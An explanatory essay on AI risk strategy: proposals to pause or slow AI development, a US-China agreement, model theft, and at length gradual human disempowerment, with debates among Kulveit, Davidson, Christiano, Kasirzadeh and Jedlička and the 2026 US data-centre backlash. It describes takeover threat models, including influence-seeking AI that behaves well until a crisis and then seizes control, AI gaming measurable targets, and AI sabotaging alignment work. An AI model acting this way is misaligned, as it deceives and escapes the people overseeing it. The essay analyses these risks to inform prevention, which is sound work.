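Some people want far more than a speed limit on AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September (listed in the references for The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote an open letter asking employees of frontier AI companies to consider leaving, according to *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026).

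If Greenblatt is right, Bengio's request could backfire. Plan D relies on a small group inside a company who care about the risk. If they resign and the company continues without them, Plan D becomes Plan E. Resignations would help if they slowed the company down or persuaded the public and the government to act. The most careful employees may be the most likely to respond to the letter, and they are also the ones the company most needs to keep.

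### Lost leads and a deal with China

The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival will take the lead. A country or company that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its current lead allows. Suppose US developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, who continue at a steady pace. The Americans could stop for nine months or work at half speed for eighteen. Either way, they would use up their lead and end up nine months behind where they would have been at full speed.

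Amodei says US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That is at most the minimum of Plan B's one-to-three-year range, so Plan B would probably also require the United States to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China's AI development. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, because he doubts that China would advance the frontier much if the United States stopped.

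Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small", but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks these two positions are hard to combine. He doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI systems helping. If making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress, and the American lead is much shorter than that, the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

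AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes such an agreement year by year. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The project recommends this but doesn't predict that it will happen. Greenblatt wrote it with five others, including Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. They call their proposal Plan A, a name Greenblatt had already used.

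Under the agreement, the two countries slow their AI development, verify each other's compliance, make their research highly transparent and spread the benefits of AI widely. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo says that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that people won't have enough on the present course. He told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers," and he thinks GDP might still double every year during the slowdown.

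Each government would worry that the other was cheating. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode discusses one answer, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side would be able to destroy the other's AI computing power, much as nuclear powers can retaliate against each other. Even an agreement that held would have drawbacks. Inspections could expose secrets, the United States would give up its lead, and everyone would wait longer for the medical and scientific benefits of advanced AI.

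In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls the joint regime with China the linchpin of the proposal. He describes a US government that realises it has no control over AI while the race continues, but whose analysts keep insisting that China will carry on if America slows down. An agreement would answer that objection, provided China wants one too. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the case for restraint is strong in principle, and that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably use a lot of it. But it raises doubts about whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries.

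Preparing for Plan A also conflicts with preparing for Plan B. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty. But without a treaty, the United States would use export controls and similar restrictions to protect its lead. Lifland would put the treaty first. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as the competition allowed and try to hold China back.

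More political will could also raise the risk of takeover. Public warnings about how powerful AI could become may make a treaty possible, but they could also lead a government to try to build it first, starting a race between countries.

### Stolen models and the timing of a pause

A developer can also lose its lead to thieves. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's fear that China could steal a superintelligence while a US company is still building it. The company would then have a rival with the same model, and could no longer slow down even if it saw its own systems going wrong. Mowshowitz considers theft a much bigger danger than rivals catching up through their own research. He thinks a company has some chance of protecting a model it uses only internally, but almost no chance of protecting one from a foreign state once it runs in commercial data centres around the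 world.

So Christiano wants developers to stop improving the algorithms behind frontier AI before they have something so valuable to steal, and to resume only when they can protect their models and research secrets. In the meantime, he would put the effort into security and alignment. His third Hinton Lecture also calls for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. According to Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, Christiano thinks people should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance that would let them slow down sharply later.

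By this reasoning, Anthropic's six-week delay may be worth more than Lifland's two or three days. One of its main purposes was to improve security around the next model, and better security would make every later pause safer.

Others would pause later, because researchers may not learn much about aligning advanced AI until they can study it. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* considers what a cautious imaginary company called Magma should do. It recommends that Magma expand its capabilities aggressively until AI speeds up software research about threefold. Until then, Magma should spend most of its safety budget on warning people about the risks, building extreme security and preparing to have AI systems do safety research. After that, Magma might automate its work safely, join a long coordinated pause or destroy itself as a company.

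Christiano's assessment of the technical options partly supports this view. He thinks better grading of AI systems' work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that future AI systems will find the solution. Pausing with today's models would delay those systems as well as the danger.

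Still, much of what Christiano wants doesn't depend on stronger models. Companies can secure their computers and governments can work out how to verify an agreement without them. The *AI 2040* proposal would also slow development rather than freeze it, so researchers would still get more capable systems to study, and more time with each.

A later pause is risky if progress is faster than expected. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). On those figures, almost three-quarters of the three-year risk came after the first year, which left time to prepare. By November he thought the risk for the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. He had also raised, from 50% to about two-thirds, his probability that the acceleration in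 AI progress would continue, though he had low confidence in the data.

Real companies may also be near the end of Magma's period of aggressive expansion. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. If so, Cotra's calculation implies that its algorithms are improving about three times as fast as before, which is roughly the point at which Redwood's advice to keep expanding stops applying.

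## How people could lose influence without a takeover

Even if a treaty or better safety research stopped AI systems from seizing power, people could still lose most of their say over the future. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI system seeking power, because people have influence partly because others need them. 80,000 Hours breaks the argument into six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly serve human interests, even though they also produce wars and pollution.
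2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. When AI supplies the work and thought, these systems will serve people less well.
4. AI may win important roles because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than a person would, which makes the problem worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
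6. People could lose their influence permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

Employers and officials are restrained partly by their need for other people's work. An employer who treats staff badly enough will lose them. An official who wants to strike opponents off the voting register needs clerks to do it, and one of them may refuse or call a journalist. The official has to take that risk into account even though the clerks have no formal veto. If software maintains the register instead, this protection disappears even if the election law doesn't change.

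Human staff also soften bad instructions. If a hospital manager demands shorter waiting lists, most doctors won't delete patients' names. An AI system that follows the instruction more literally might shorten the list while making care worse, and the manager may be slow to notice because she sees the length of the list rather than the care.

Competition explains why people would go along with this. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours describes, a financial firm adopts AI systems that trade better than its human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters gain power, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better business strategy. The directors still have the legal right to overrule the AI, but doing so becomes more damaging each year.

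### A state that lives on AI profits

Tax revenue shows how the same thing could happen to a government. Take an imaginary country that raises 100 units of revenue a year, mostly from people's wages and spending. Over twenty years, AI halves what it can collect from people and multiplies what it can collect from companies:

| Source of revenue | At the start | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| People's wages and spending | 80 | 40 |
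| Company profits, increasingly from AI | 20 | 160 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

The government now has twice as much revenue. It can afford better hospitals and larger benefits, so voters may well re-elect the politicians responsible. But a general strike, which could once have cut revenue by up to 80%, could now cut it by only 20%. The government would still have more money than it did before its revenue doubled. If the AI companies moved a quarter of their business abroad, the government would lose as much as if every worker went on strike.

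The government's incentives change too. A state that taxes wages recovers some of its spending on schools when the pupils grow up and earn more. In the later economy, it gets little back from schools and a great deal from power stations and data centres. A minister who cares about children can still fund schools, but the finance ministry no longer has a financial reason to support her.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse that economists associate with oil and minerals. They argue that those in power have less reason to look after citizens whose labour has little economic value.

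Oil is an imperfect guide to how strong this effect would be. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it still is one, so a change in revenue doesn't by itself destroy a government's accountability. This is a reason to expect established democracies to hold out longer than new ones. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army. A state that used AI for all of these would depend on its citizens less than any oil state does, so the comparison probably understates how far the incentives could shift.

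### How one loss leads to another

In the imaginary country, AI companies come to fund most of the government's spending and may also supply the systems that draft its laws. If the companies ask parliament to drop a rule that a human must approve loans or medical treatment, parliament has a strong reason to agree. People's economic losses have then reduced their political influence, and as a result more of them lose jobs in which their judgement mattered.

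A small model helps to show when such a loop is dangerous. Suppose people lose 10% of their economic influence, and each percentage point lost in the economy costs them k points in politics, and the other way round. The total economic loss is then

10% / (1 − k²).

If k is 0.5, the loss settles at about 13%. If k is 0.9, it settles at about 53%. If k is 1 or more, the loss never settles, and people keep losing influence until they have none. The argument for complete disempowerment therefore depends on how strongly losses in one area cause losses in another, not just on whether they do, and nobody has measured the strength of these links.

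Culture is the third part of the loop. Ideas that led communities to stop working or raising children have tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limit disappears once machines do the work, because a society could then adopt beliefs that are terrible for people and still be productive. AI systems would also write many of the articles, songs and arguments that spread beliefs. People might come to see human decision-making as slow and unsafe, and so hand more decisions to AI.

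Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, praises the point about cultural limits but doubts the conclusion. He argues that if people still have most of the money, AI systems will have to make what people want. He also expects people who fall for harmful content to visibly do badly, and others to copy those who are doing well. Kulveit replies that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture does much to create them. Some very rich people already take their political ideas from anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money. This shows that wealth doesn't protect people from bad ideas, though these rich people have mostly kept their wealth.

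### A slow decline can end suddenly

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a gradual failure in two parts, years before Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Christiano assumes that developers have failed to make AI systems pursue what people intend, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues do not need.

The first part of his story, "going out with a whimper", is about easily measured targets. A political campaign can test thousands of messages to see which ones win votes, but it can't use the same method to find out whether its victory would be good for the voters. Machine learning makes people far better at the first kind of task than at the second, so society increasingly gets what it can measure. In the story, reported crime falls because the police have learned to suppress complaints, and investors own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them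 into believing that their money is changing the world.

For a while, people notice bad targets and replace them. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to reason about unaided, so they need AI systems to correct it, and those systems have measurable targets of their own. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really are getting richer. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

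The second part, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because a good record is the best way to get more responsibility. Choosing the systems that seem nicest doesn't solve this, because seeming nice then becomes the best strategy for gaining influence.

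These systems behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, which puts others in conditions they were never trained for, and they fail too. Once society can no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling what happens next than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

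Even if people lose influence slowly, the failure that follows could be fast and leave little time to respond. Fixing small failures might also remove a useful warning. Christiano suggests that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one before the failure they can't recover from.

Kasirzadeh's scenario of blackouts, market crashes and war also ends abruptly, but it doesn't require AI systems with aims of their own. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the scenario, most of the harm comes from people using AI. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people stop saying what they think, and financial firms sell products so complicated that buyers can't tell them from safe investments.

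Each of these problems makes the others harder to deal with. By the time the power fails, the financial products have weakened markets that might otherwise have withstood the outage, and years of fabricated news have left people unwilling to trust official instructions. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another.

Moderate harms can combine into an extreme one when they weaken several backup systems at once. Suppose a society collapses only if five independent safeguards all fail in the same crisis, and each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of collapse is then one in 100,000. If AI raises each safeguard's chance of failing to 50%, the chance of collapse rises to one in 32. Someone who studied only one safeguard would see its chance of failing rise fivefold, and could miss the much larger rise in the chance of collapse.

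Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms by saying that the complexity is realistic, and she recommends computer simulations of how the harms interact. She also sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risk is less likely than decisive risk. But there is no good reason to assume the two are equally likely without estimates for the links between the harms.

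### Whether everyone would lose power

Davidson's main criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is that most people might lose power without humanity as a whole losing it. If machines do all the work, nobody earns a wage, but the people who own the machines receive all the income. If AI systems somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. The likely result is a small group with enormous wealth and power, which is frightening but would still leave humans in control.

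The same goes for governments. Davidson accepts that a state might stop caring about citizens it no longer needs, but he doesn't see why the president, senior officials and heads of AI companies would also lose power if their AI systems are aligned. These people could become the only ones with influence without planning a coup, just by letting markets and competition take their course.

Defenders of the paper reply that ownership is less secure than it sounds, because it depends on a state willing to enforce it. People who lose their savings today can go back to work, but in a fully automated economy they would have nothing else to live on. This reply is strongest for ordinary shareholders and pensioners, and weaker for the people who control the state, since they would decide whose property to protect.

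Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though developers have solved alignment, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He spent a couple of days on his notes and calls them very rough. Whether everyone loses power or a few people keep it affects tractability. If a few hundred people end up in charge, they can still decide to share power again, but they have the most to lose by it.

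He also tries to construct the most plausible scenario in which everyone loses power. About 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival regions, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned and spend part of their effort on things that nobody values. People use them anyway to gain an advantage over competitors, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that an AI's preferences deserve respect or that only the next few years matter. Most people choose assistants that play down the danger. A sensible minority invests carefully and keeps some control, but its share of the world's resources continues to shrink.

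Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. Its weak point is the assumption that AI systems would remain slightly misaligned for years while millions of them, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, worked on alignment. He expects them either to make good progress or to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger is the familiar one of AI systems seeking power.

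Some people would welcome part of the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Davidson thinks not handing decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. 80,000 Hours also allows that people could flourish in a society run by benevolent AI systems, but it worries that people would give up control without meaning to, perhaps to machines that have no conscious experience.

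### Whether aligned advisers would prevent it

Probably the most important objection to the paper is that if AI systems are aligned and wise, people could ask them where things are heading. Before a company or a government adopted a new arrangement, its leaders would ask whether they would still be in control in twenty years, and if the answer was no, they would choose something else. They wouldn't have to care about humanity to do this, because shareholders and presidents want to keep their own power.

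AI advisers could also help rivals cooperate. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking a promise. Truthful AI systems could warn them all if they were heading for disaster.

Kulveit answers that leaders have less freedom than this assumes. A prime minister or chief executive spends much of the day doing what the state or the company requires, and often keeps the job only by doing so. He expects institutions to align their AI systems with the institutions' interests, not with those of the people who nominally run them. An AI adviser might then truthfully tell a worried citizen that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. But it might refuse to help with the reform, because other AI systems are checking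 that it does nothing to destabilise the government.

He compares the leaders of such institutions to the British monarch, in whose name the government still acts and collects taxes. Critics point out that English kings lost their power through open conflict, since Parliament fought a civil war against one and beheaded him, and later drove out another. The monarchy is a good example of formal authority outlasting real power, but not of power slipping away before anyone notices.

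Much of the disagreement is about how much power organisations would lose by keeping people in charge. If two organisations start out equally powerful, one might tell its AI systems to make it as powerful as possible, while the other tells them to do the same provided that its human leaders remain in control. If this condition reduces the second organisation's strength by 30% once, while it makes sure that its AI systems are aligned, it will be 70% as strong as its rival from then on. If it instead loses 5% of its relative strength every year, it will be 36% as strong after 20 years and 8% as strong after 50.

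Optimists expect keeping people in control to set a group back only once, because aligned AI systems can compete as hard for their owners as other AI systems can, and keeping the owners alive and informed uses very few resources. Pessimists expect it to keep setting the group back, because people take hours or weeks to make a decision that AI systems could make in seconds, and each new generation of AI needs checking again. If a group really trusts its AI systems, the optimists seem to be right, since the group doesn't have to approve every decision. But groups that skip the checks will move faster than groups that insist on evidence before they trust a system.

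Amodei has said that AI is advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up. Anthropic has responded with a six-week delay and some short waiting periods, but it continues to build stronger models, partly because its rivals do. This is some evidence for Kulveit's view that leaders can see a danger and still feel unable to stop. Better advice might still help, because the companies lack an agreement they can trust, and AI systems might help them reach one.

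### Why it could be harder to fix than misalignment

In the imaginary country that lives on AI profits, all the systems may be working as their owners intended, leaving no misaligned model to retrain or switch off. An auditor could inspect every system and correctly report no faults, even though citizens had lost most of their influence over the government.

It would also be hard to say who ought to act, because each party gained from what it did. The company that replaced its staff was keeping up with its competitors, and the government that taxed the profits was paying for hospitals. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and each firm that replaces its staff gains $10 million but does $50 million of damage to human influence, spread equally over the owners of all the firms. (The figures are invented, and it is doubtful that influence can be given a price.) A firm's own owners bear only $50,000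 of the damage it does, so they go ahead. If all 1,000 firms do the same, each firm's owners gain $10 million and lose $50 million.

A law could in principle solve this by making every firm hold back at once, as pollution laws do. But regulators can test a river for pollution, while there is no agreed way to measure how much influence people have. Wages and voter turnout are easy to count, but both could stay high while influence fell, if the government paid people well and ignored their votes. A measure that counted the decisions people hand to AI systems could overstate the loss, because someone who lets an AI system make his investment decisions gives up little power if he can take them back whenever he likes.

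The lack of a measure also makes it hard to give gradual disempowerment the kind of solvability score 80,000 Hours uses for other problems. Nobody can say whether doubling the effort would remove 5% of the loss without knowing how big the loss is. Misalignment is hard to measure too, but researchers can at least count how often a model lies in a test and see whether the number falls.

Reversal could become impossible well before anyone has settled on a measure. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers that were together far more powerful than humans. People would have no other way to get the work done, and eventually they couldn't undo the change, because nearly all of those doing anything in the world would be AI systems that didn't want them to. If the AI workers were instead willing to step aside,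 people would face the lesser but still serious problem of running an economy they no longer understood.

Even so, gradual disempowerment may be no less tractable than sudden takeover. If Davidson is right that only a few governments and companies matter, few people have to agree. Much also depends on whether the public would resist while it still has the votes and jobs that give it leverage.

### What figures on AI use can show

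Whether people are coming to depend on AI is the easiest part of the argument to check. Surveys of adoption are a place to start, but they often count a firm whose staff tidy up emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that lets AI decide whom to hire. Narayanan and Kapoor found that few people used "thinking" models in the models' first year. This is evidence that habits change slowly, but it is weak evidence about the smaller number of organisations that make the most important decisions.

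A better test is what an organisation would lose if it stopped using AI. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's twofold speed-up to AI, so giving up AI would cut the company's pace by about 40%, if those uncertain figures are right. That is heavy dependence for a company in a race, but Anthropic's people still set its direction, and they have chosen to keep new models out of capabilities research for 14 days at a time. So far, the company shows that people can come to depend on AI very quickly, but not that they have lost control as a result.

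Employment figures for young people help test a different step, the claim that employers will stop needing human workers. A firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses experienced staff, so the effect might appear first among people in their early twenties whose jobs AI can partly do. A general slump would also reduce their hiring, so researchers need to compare them with older workers in the same jobs and with young workers in jobs that AI affects less. Even a clear effect would show only that some people had lost bargaining power at work. They could still vote, and a large group of angry young voters might gain political influence for a while.

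Studies of how people use AI assistants can look for dependence in private life. They might count conversations in which someone asks the assistant to decide whether a partner is in the wrong, or sends a message the assistant wrote unedited. Such counts can reveal habits that may weaken people's judgement, but they can't show whether the person would have decided differently alone, or would have followed a friend's advice just as closely. They are also only distantly related to the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues, which is about whether governments and companies still need people at all. Citizens could lose influence over both without depending on assistants in their private lives.

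## Whether societies would notice and reverse the loss

People would lose their influence permanently only if they failed to win it back while they still could. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that writers on gradual AI risk take this failure for granted. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he finds that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues both describe many feedback loops, all of which make the loss worse. Neither includes a loop in which a loss makes people angry enough to stop the next one.

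### Resistance that the scenarios leave out

Jedlička considers how people's interpretation of events could shape resistance to AI. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money. Similarly, the public can become angry at AI over layoffs that were caused by a company's own bad decisions. Resistance could therefore begin before people have lost much influence to AI. It could also be misdirected, if people blamed foreign competitors for jobs lost to AI.

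People also organise, and Jedlička cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier victims of automation. But AI also creates supporters, such as the employees of AI companies and their suppliers. He imagines these "AI-loyalists" in open conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or their independence.

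Some resistance may come from what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A person might reject even good advice from an AI system because it feels like an order. Others may become attached to the systems. Jedlička describes a study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away.

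He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, so AI may spread at different speeds and meet different obstacles. Kulveit and colleagues expect a global and permanent loss. A country that kept people in charge would be an exception, although competitors might later overtake it.

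Jedlička calls the most extreme reaction a "social singularity". "Singularity" usually means a technological threshold beyond which AI improves explosively and transforms society. A social singularity is a sudden break in how society behaves because people expect that threshold, and it can happen before any machine gets there. Protest counts only if it becomes strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. People frightened by a prediction of runaway AI could then stop it from coming true.

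Conflict could change the course of the decline without making it safe. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen the people in power and delay change for decades, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public thinks. A government facing an anti-AI movement would also have a new reason to buy automated surveillance, which would speed up the loss the movement wanted to stop. He makes a good case that the decline would not be smooth, but he doesn't specify when resistance would succeed.

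Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, goes some way towards an answer. He argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The Year 2000 computer bug is one of his examples. But he thinks people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster in these conditions:

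- It arrives too fast for them to react.
- They can't easily see it, or can't tell whether it will happen.
- More immediate concerns push it aside.
- Conflicts or free-riding stop them from cooperating.
- The problem is technically harder than they first thought.

A gradual loss of influence probably doesn't meet the first condition, but it fits the next three well. There is no agreed measure of human influence, people have more immediate concerns such as this month's bills, and each firm gains from replacing its staff but bears only part of the harm.

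### Why people might see the loss and fail to stop it

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice the loss and act. They reply that people would be losing the tools they would need to do so.

| Means of resistance | Why it works now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers need their staff | AI systems that can do the work |
| Pressure from taxpayers | Governments need taxes on wages and spending | Large tax revenues from AI profits |
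| Votes | Human officials understand the laws and carry them out | Laws that only AI systems can follow or apply |
| Protest and revolt | Police and soldiers may refuse orders | Automated surveillance and weapons |
| Independent media | Reporters can reach and persuade an audience | AI-made content that crowds them out |

A society's last resort is revolt, and even a dictator depends on the loyalty of his soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government. Jedlička objects that they assume such a state would succeed and say little about the conflict that would come first. Both could be right, because a revolt is much more likely to succeed before the state automates its police than afterwards.

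Some remedies would also reduce people's influence in another way. If people lose their wages, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. A government could also regulate AI content to protect its citizens from manipulation, but this would give it power over what they read and say.

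A cultural loss may be the hardest to notice. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but that culture shapes what they want in the first place. Someone who has grown up with AI companions may see nothing wrong with having few human friends. The paper is probably too confident that people would notice a political loss, because elections could continue for years after officials could no longer carry out the results. But if it is right about culture, a contented public is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

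People could also be politically active and still neglect their loss of influence. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), AI systems that select news to hold people's attention will favour short-lived, emotional issues over slow, structural ones. For example, voters might repeatedly force ministers to resign without asking who writes the ministry's policies.

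### The point of no return

A gradual loss of human influence becomes irreversible when people no longer have enough influence to regain what they have lost. This happens before they have lost all of it, and it may happen before any visible harm. They might find out only when they try to reverse course. For instance, a parliament could order its ministries to stop using an AI system, then learn that no one on staff knows how to pay pensions without it.

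This idea helps explain an online argument about whether Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes an existential risk. One critic put the chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe below 0.1%. The critic expected companies and governments to adopt AI systems over decades, with each system running only a small part of the world and different systems pursuing different goals. In the critic's view, if an AI-run factory used so much oxygen that people suffered, journalists would report it, victims would sue, and politicians would regulate it.

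One reply was that this argument works only early in the story. Once people have lost effective control of the media and government, AI systems would settle the oxygen question among themselves, and human complaints would matter only if some of those systems cared about them. Another participant put the chance of extinction at around 90%. The critic later became less confident after realising that the story involved more powerful AI than they had assumed, but still thought a catastrophe unlikely.

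The two sides disagree partly because they define catastrophe differently. The critic argued that isolated peoples in the Amazon would survive the failure of technology they don't use, and that Europe eventually recovered from the fall of Rome. These are reasons to doubt extinction or a permanent collapse, but weaker reasons to doubt a permanent loss of power, which people could live through in comfort. On the oxygen example, though, both sides could agree that lawsuits and regulation would work early and fail late, and they disagree about whether people would act in time.

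### How quickly people would have to act

Some invented numbers show how much depends on speed. Suppose people lose a fixed share, r, of their remaining leverage each year. Their leverage falls to a fraction m of its original level after

t = ln m / ln(1 − r)

years. At a loss of 10% a year, half of it is gone in 6.6 years, and at 20% a year, half is gone in 3.1 years. Nobody knows how much leverage people would need to reverse the loss, so the table gives three possibilities:

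| Leverage lost each year | Years until 75% is left | Years until 50% is left | Years until 25% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 | 13.5 | 27.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

People can reverse the loss only if they notice it, agree on a remedy and pass a law before their leverage falls too far. Suppose noticing takes two years, agreeing another two and legislating one, and that they need at least half their original leverage to succeed. They finish with more than a year to spare if their leverage falls by 10% a year, but almost two years too late if it falls by 20%.

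A quick, incomplete measure could give a slower correction time to succeed. If a temporary law cut the annual loss from 20% to 10% after the first year, people would keep at least half their leverage for about five and a half years instead of three. The five-year correction would then succeed, even though the temporary law had restored none of the lost leverage.

Both sides would object to the fixed rate of loss. Jedlička would expect losses to provoke resistance, which would lower the rate. Kulveit and colleagues would expect each loss to make the next law harder to pass, so the five years might become eight. People could also lose leverage suddenly, for example when an army replaces most of its soldiers with machines in one year.

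### How long earlier corrections took

The response to ozone depletion is an encouraging precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals in 1987, 13 years after the first warning. The thinning ozone layer didn't make voters or governments any less able to ban the chemicals during that time, whereas a public losing 10% of its leverage a year would have only about a quarter left after 13 years.

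Industrial Britain is a closer comparison because new machines there did reduce some workers' bargaining power. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička uses both as evidence that people resist, but he admits that the direct effects were often short-lived. The government sent troops against the Luddites and made frame-breaking punishable by death. Parliament did not limit women and young people in textile mills to a ten-hour day until 1847.

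Workers lost the early fights, but they could keep organising and striking for decades because the factories still needed them. If AI replaced nearly all workers, a movement that lost its first fight might not get a second chance. If its leverage fell by 10% a year, less than 3% would be left after 35 years.

Climate change shows that noticing a problem may not be enough to reverse it. Governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992, yet global carbon dioxide emissions were more than 50% higher thirty years later. Schubert blames free-riding and more immediate concerns. Countries competing to adopt AI face much the same temptation to free-ride, since each would like the others to hold back first.

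### The revolt against data centres

Americans resisted AI much faster in 2026, mainly by opposing data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. An early sign came in November 2025, when Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's utilities. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that electricity costs were a key issue. In a Gallup poll the following spring, seven in ten people opposed building data centres in their area. According to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), thousands of people testified against them at local government buildings, and more than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the November midterm elections.

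Texas changed course within months. In 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called the state the "epicenter of AI development". On 3 August 2026 he stopped new data centres from connecting to the main Texas grid until regulators had audited their use of power and water, as Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them.

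The pause had large gaps. Projects that generated their own power, or that were in one of about 50 counties outside the main grid, may have been exempt from the August order, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Campaigners found in October that the environmental agency was still clearing some permits. The agency began issuing permits again on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's order and more than three weeks before the audit's findings were due. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended. Texas therefore imposed a quick, temporary measure that can buy time, but the pause on permits ended before the information it was meant to produce was available.

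By then voters had voted Abbott out as well. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, entered the race with little money and promised a moratorium on data centres until legislators passed new protections. Abbott's campaign spent $180 million, according to AP's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa elected Texas’ first Latina governor*. Data centres weren't the only reason she won. She also campaigned on the cost of living, education and corruption, and Republicans did badly across the country.

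The local ballots are clearer evidence, because people voted directly on data centres. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 measures in ten states. The industry won only one, in a small town in North Dakota. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Money didn't decide these votes. One campaign group estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, though that figure may be exaggerated.

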